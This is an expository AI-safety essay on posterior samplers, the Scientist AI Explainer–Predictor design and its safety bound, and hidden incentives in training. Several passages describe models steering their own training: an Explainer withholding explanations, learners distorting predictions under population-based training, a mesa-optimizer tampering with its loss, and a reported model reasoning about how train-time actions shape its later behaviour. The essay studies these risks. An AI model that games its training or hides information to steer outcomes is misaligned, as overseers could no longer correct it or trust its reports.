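In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected enough true posterior samples to measure the problem directly. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a 0.8-billion-parameter model, limiting each response to 50 tokens. The task was to sample only responses with a certain feature, such as a profane word or a Chinese character, in the same proportions as the original model. R is the frozen model's probability of the response if the feature is present and zero otherwise, so the target is fixed.

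The 21 tasks involved features that appear in about one in ten to one in 100,000 responses. GFlowNet fine-tuning and the other published training methods generally did no better than supervised fine-tuning on true posterior samples with the same compute, even counting the compute used to find those samples. The one exception was that the GFlowNet had a slightly lower reverse KL at its largest compute budget, by less than one standard error. Large errors came mostly from failed runs on the tasks with the rarest features, where the methods found few examples to learn from. The target was fixed and the reward was exact, so a moving target or an inaccurate reward can't explain these failures.

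This result suggests that a GFlowNet loss can't replace a large supply of posterior samples when the sampler almost never finds a good response by itself. It is consistent with the gains that Hu and colleagues reported over supervised fine-tuning, because they had only 50 worked solutions to imitate.

Most language-model problems are much larger. Even with only 1,000 plausible tokens at each step, there are 10^150 possible responses of 50 tokens, and the reasoning in *FlowRL* could run to 8,192 tokens. There are too many responses to list, and collecting posterior samples by rejection takes too much compute when good answers are rare. Tests for missing modes that rely on either method are therefore unavailable.

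The sampler's earlier training also makes it strongly favour some outputs from the start. This bias makes learning possible, since random tokens would almost never form a valid solution, but it also limits which solutions are sampled during training. Bartoldson and colleagues generate 24 answers to each maths question and train on 20, partly because separate draws can produce the same text. A solution with a probability of one in a billion under the starting model satisfies the requirement of full support, but a run like theirs, with about 100,000 training answers, would almost certainly never include it.

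## Could a sampler's choice of training points become a way of steering?

An AI predictor can't learn from an explanation it is never given, just as a language model can't learn from a solution it never writes. In the Scientist AI proposal, one learned component chooses the explanations and another evaluates them. The developers want the system to warn people about harmful actions, so it matters what happens when the first component leaves out an explanation.

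### A proposer and a judge

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the two components the Explainer and the Predictor. Given a query, the Explainer writes a few hidden statements, claims that could help explain the matter but nobody has observed directly. If the query concerns an author who wrote that a drug works, the hidden statements might include "the drug works" and "the manufacturer paid the author". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability. The program then samples which statements are true, gets an answer from the Predictor for each sample, and averages the answers.

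This improves answers in use, much as a proof sketch can justify more confidence in a conjecture than intuition does. The Explainer also affects training, because the Predictor learns about things that are not observed through the statements the Explainer proposes. The paper calls the Explainer a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the Predictor has to be neutral, and that the Explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as a neutral judge evaluates them. They compare this to proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier makes good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

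The comparison works well for arguments that contain a false step, because the verifier can reject that step no matter who wrote it. It works less well for judging whether an action is safe, because the correct answer depends on every way the action could cause harm. If the Explainer leaves one out, the Predictor has no false step to reject.

The 2026 paper's definitions also make the separation less clear. Its symbol for the Predictor, Q, covers the full answer, including any average over the Explainer's statements, so a biased Explainer can bias Q directly. The Explainer's proposals are also part of the training process, which has its own neutrality requirement.

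### What a missing statement does

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 paper that no method can guarantee finding every good theory. In the four-hypothesis example, suppose an action has a 90% chance of causing harm if hypothesis 11 is true and a 0.1% chance otherwise. Since 11 has a posterior probability of 0.49, the correct estimate is 44%. If the sampler never proposes 11, a system that averages over sampled theories will report 0.1%, even though every score it computed and every forecast it made under a particular theory is correct.

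The 2026 design is less fragile because the Explainer proposes statements that may be true or false. Suppose it proposes only "the first answer is 1", which has a probability of 50%. The exact chance of harm is 88.2% if the statement is true and 0.1% if it is false, so the average is again 44%. With an exact Predictor, any choice of statement gives the right answer.

A real Predictor has to learn those conditional probabilities. If training omits 11, the Predictor may generalise from the other three combinations and estimate the risk at 0.1% whether the first answer is 0 or 1. Its overall estimate is then 0.1% too. These three estimates are consistent with one another, so a loss that measures only their consistency is zero, even though training on 11 would have exposed the error.

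Two of the paper's requirements reduce this risk. When someone has asserted a claim, the Explainer's hidden statements must include whether that claim is true. Training therefore covers dangers that people have written about, though not ones nobody has described. Training must also give a minimum share of its weight to questions about harm, but asking these questions often doesn't help if the explanation needed to correct the answer never comes up.

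In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the proposal, Bengio (2025) says that such a system might withhold what it knows but would not lie when highly confident, given enough data and computation. Users could then treat uncertainty as a reason not to act. This policy can fail before training is complete, because missing a route to harm can lead the system to answer "safe" with confidence instead of "unknown".

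### The safety bound

The proposal puts a guardrail between the Predictor and its users. Developers specify a harmful event, H. Before releasing an answer, the program uses the Predictor to estimate the log-odds of H if it releases the answer and if it gives none. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a set amount or more, the program withholds it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, deploying it raises the log-odds of H above a second threshold. The exact posterior supplies the log-odds for this definition, so a Predictor can't pass by underestimating its own risk. Their theorem states that, at any point in training,

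probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short:

1. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss.
2. Find the fraction of dangerous Predictors in each band when networks are initialised at random. R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
3. Find how many times larger training makes the fraction in each band. C_bad is an upper limit on this factor.
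4. After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands.

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound is 1 and gives no information. The paper describes the theorem as algebraic once its condition on C_bad is granted, so the case for safety depends on the reasons given for expecting both R_shell and C_bad to be small.

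They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot and causes severe harm only if it misjudges 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They argue that C_bad is small because training never receives a signal about the effects of deployment, so nothing directs it towards the rare dangerous Predictors.

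The paper describes the chatbot figure as only illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Dropping that assumption can make an enormous difference. Suppose 1% of Predictors have never learned that a chatbot can make someone vulnerable gradually, and therefore misjudge all 10,000 turns. The dangerous fraction is then at least 1%. The paper excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes from its scope, but one missing explanation can coordinate thousands of mistakes without anything aiming at harm. The definition of a dangerous Predictor includes such cases because it depends on the effect of the errors, not their cause.

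R_shell is also hard to measure. Almost no randomly initialised network has a low loss, so testing random draws reveals little about the bands that training reaches. The paper suggests searching those bands for dangerous Predictors, and notes that such a search could disprove a claim that R_shell is small but not prove it.

They offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt the condition on C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system is safe in the limit if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe. The safety of that guardrail needs its own check, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. The argument also assumes that training converges, which may not happen if the Explainer keeps omitting the same statements.

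### Does choosing the points break the symmetry?

The formal requirement on training allows each update to depend on the current Predictor, as long as training treats equally probable futures alike. The paper doesn't cover what this means for a learned Explainer, so this section applies the definition to the lottery with equally probable red and blue balls.

| How the program chooses statements | Are red and blue treated alike? |
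|---|---|
| Favour those where the Predictor's error is larger | Yes |
| Use a fixed list with more statements about red | No |
| Use a learned Explainer that starts from random parameters | Possibly, on average over many runs, but not necessarily in any one run |
| Reward the Explainer when deployment turns out well | No, and this also breaks the ban on rewarding consequences |

A rule that selects questions about harm more often can also fail the requirement. For example, if a red ball would cause an accident and a blue one would not, swapping the colours turns a question about the accident into one about an equally probable but harmless event. The requirement gives both questions the same weight. Developers can still train heavily on questions about harm if they train as heavily on the harmless counterparts.

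The learned Explainer is the hardest case because its own parameters affect the next update, while the formal condition refers only to the Predictor's state before and after each update. The natural way to extend the condition is to rearrange the Explainer's parameters along with the Predictor. Training could then be neutral over many runs even though the Explainer in each run has accidental preferences.

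Training can be neutral over many runs and still leave a lasting bias in each one. On-policy training of the sampler that chooses two answers independently favors neither 00 nor 11 on average, but each run ends up leaning towards one of them, even though the sampler gets no reward for consequences.

This can make C_bad large. Each independent sampler can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the log-odds of its two answers. If visits are uniform and Ẑ is refitted, all points at the same distance from the centre have the same squared error, so a loss band is a thin ring. Suppose that samplers within one degree of the direction towards 00 are dangerous, and that random initialisation favours no direction. Then 1 in 180 samplers in any ring is dangerous. Half of all on-policy training runs end at the solution leaning towards 00, which lies exactly in that direction, so C_bad is 90 and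 the bound is 50%. With training on uniform visits, every run would have ended at the even spread at the centre.

Real Predictors have far more dimensions, and nothing suggests that their training would favour dangerous directions in particular. But a symmetric process can still concentrate on a few solutions out of very many, so the argument for a small C_bad needs a reason why those few would not include dangerous ones. The paper's coverage requirement calls for a fixed distribution of training queries, which removes this particular feedback. A learned Explainer can bring some of it back by choosing the statements that accompany each query.

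### Incentives that gradient descent leaves unused

So far the bias has been accidental. Steering in a stronger sense would mean that training favours a network because of how its choices affect later training or the world.

In *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) argues that supervised learning usually gives little support to this kind of steering. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse to make a later one easier. The gradient on the first question penalises the worse answer. The gradient on the later question strengthens whatever parts of the network produce the easy answer, including parts that did nothing to make it easy. These parts, which Demski calls parasites, share the benefit without having been penalised, so the manipulating part tends to lose influence. The loss depends on the network through both its answer to the current question and its influence on later ones,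 but training follows only the first dependence, as if a stop-gradient were applied to the second.

Demski makes a similar argument about idealised Bayesian learning. A hypothesis that shaped predictions to make the data easier to predict would lose accuracy by doing so. A rival that only predicted the easier data would gain probability until the first hypothesis had too little influence to continue.

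The argument depends on how training assigns credit. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested what happens when a second process selects among whole learners. In their simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error in the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lowers the error the learner can expect in the next round.

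Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning (using one learning process to adjust another) that trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations then often learned to make the distorted prediction, although the loss function had not changed. Copying a whole network reinforces every part of it, including the part that lost accuracy by distorting the prediction, so Demski's parasites no longer get the benefit separately.

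The second experiment was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by one point. The agent's update counted only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect, and without meta-learning it did. With population-based training, agents often cooperated, sometimes even when selection took place after every step.

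Krueger and colleagues attribute the single-step result to a correlation between cooperation and current reward. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, can make the same mistake without any selection. In three of five runs, a version that ignored all future rewards still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Making a learner ignore future rewards therefore doesn't always remove the incentive.

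In a simulated news service, showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This extra shift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. At lower accuracies, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

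The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each sacrifice. It brought behaviour close to normal in most of the simple tests, although one small population still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

Selection could create a similar problem for posterior samplers, even with a fixed R and no contact with the world. As the independent samplers showed, a sampler that undersamples one of two modes can have a much lower error on its own draws than one that covers both. If developers trained many samplers and copied those with the lowest error on their own draws, they would favor samplers that avoid difficult regions. A stop-gradient inside each update wouldn't prevent this. Scoring all the samplers on the same points, chosen independently of them, would remove the advantage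 of avoiding those regions.

### Objections and replies

Demski warns that a selection process with no preference about some effect can still produce agents that do have a preference about it. A network might develop an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, which is an internal process that pursues a goal. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai suggests that such a process might try to minimise the number stored as the loss, and eventually tamper with the computer instead of improving its answers. Another commenter finds this unlikely because a goal defined by a memory location requires a detailed model of the computer. This commenter expects training to produce simpler goals. Dai replies that enough training on diverse data could still favour the more complex goal.

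Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use their bound to answer the general worry about inner optimizers. They argue that a harmful pattern of errors, whatever its cause, must be rare within its loss band unless training happens to favour it. They add that a hidden goal should tend to become visible because the Predictor's reasoning passes through statements in ordinary language. An explanation involving a scheming agent should therefore appear among the Explainer's samples, where people can inspect it. This second argument assumes that the Explainer generates that explanation, so it is weakest if the Explainer itself is the problem.

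A related objection comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it has learned internally. The authors accept that they haven't fully solved this problem, since a network may contain information that never appears in its statements. When an audience member asked after the 2025 talk which part of the plan was likely to be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of the hidden statements might drift from their ordinary ones. He suggested testing for this by comparing the system's use of language with that of a normal language model.

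Critics may also doubt that a passive predictor could compete with systems that run experiments, search for information and use tools. One reply is that separate, audited code can do these things while the Predictor only answers questions. Any learned component that selects tools should be scored on lowering the training loss, not on its effects on the world. Similarly, an Explainer could be rewarded for statements that reduce the Predictor's error on a fixed set of questions. It would then have an incentive to find missing explanations, at least when their absence causes errors on those questions.

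### Models that reason about their own training

Some language models already consider how training will change them. In an October 2026 report from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Højmark and Newman describe transcripts in which GLM-5.3, a large language model, reasons that a bad action might be reinforced and so become more likely later (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model sometimes took this into account when deciding how to act. The researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and it appeared in tasks that didn't mention training.

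In the examples Højmark and Newman found, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. They warn that the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals by behaving well during training and differently afterwards. They suspect that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" during reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about the training or test it may be in, and observed elaborate examples in one of its models towards the end of reinforcement learning.

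The posterior samplers in earlier sections also affect their own training through the points they draw. But a sampler for four hypotheses, or for causal diagrams, has no representation of its training and doesn't choose a draw for its effect on the next update, so the feedback comes from the algorithm. A language-model agent learns from text about people and AI systems, can represent that it is in training, and may have learned through reinforcement to choose actions for their results. It can therefore choose an output because of the update that output will cause.

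The Predictor is closer to a sampler in this respect, although it must understand language. It keeps no memory between queries, and the 2026 paper says it should not start from a pretrained language model. It might correctly predict how a given answer would change a later version of itself, but its training would not reward it for choosing that answer.

The paper sets no such rule for the Explainer, which must generate statements in natural language much as a reasoning model does. A developer might well build it from an existing language model and improve it by reinforcement learning. If it then reasoned as GLM-5.3 sometimes does, it could withhold a statement to keep the Predictor from learning about it. The choice of training points would then be a way of steering, even if the Predictor judged every statement it received without bias.

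Nobody has reported this in an Explainer. Højmark and Newman urge developers to look for such reasoning during training and to disclose what they find. Searching an Explainer's transcripts could reveal a statement that it considered and then withheld. To find statements it never wrote down, developers would need to get proposals from another source, such as human experts or a separately trained model, and check whether adding them changes the Predictor's estimates of harm.
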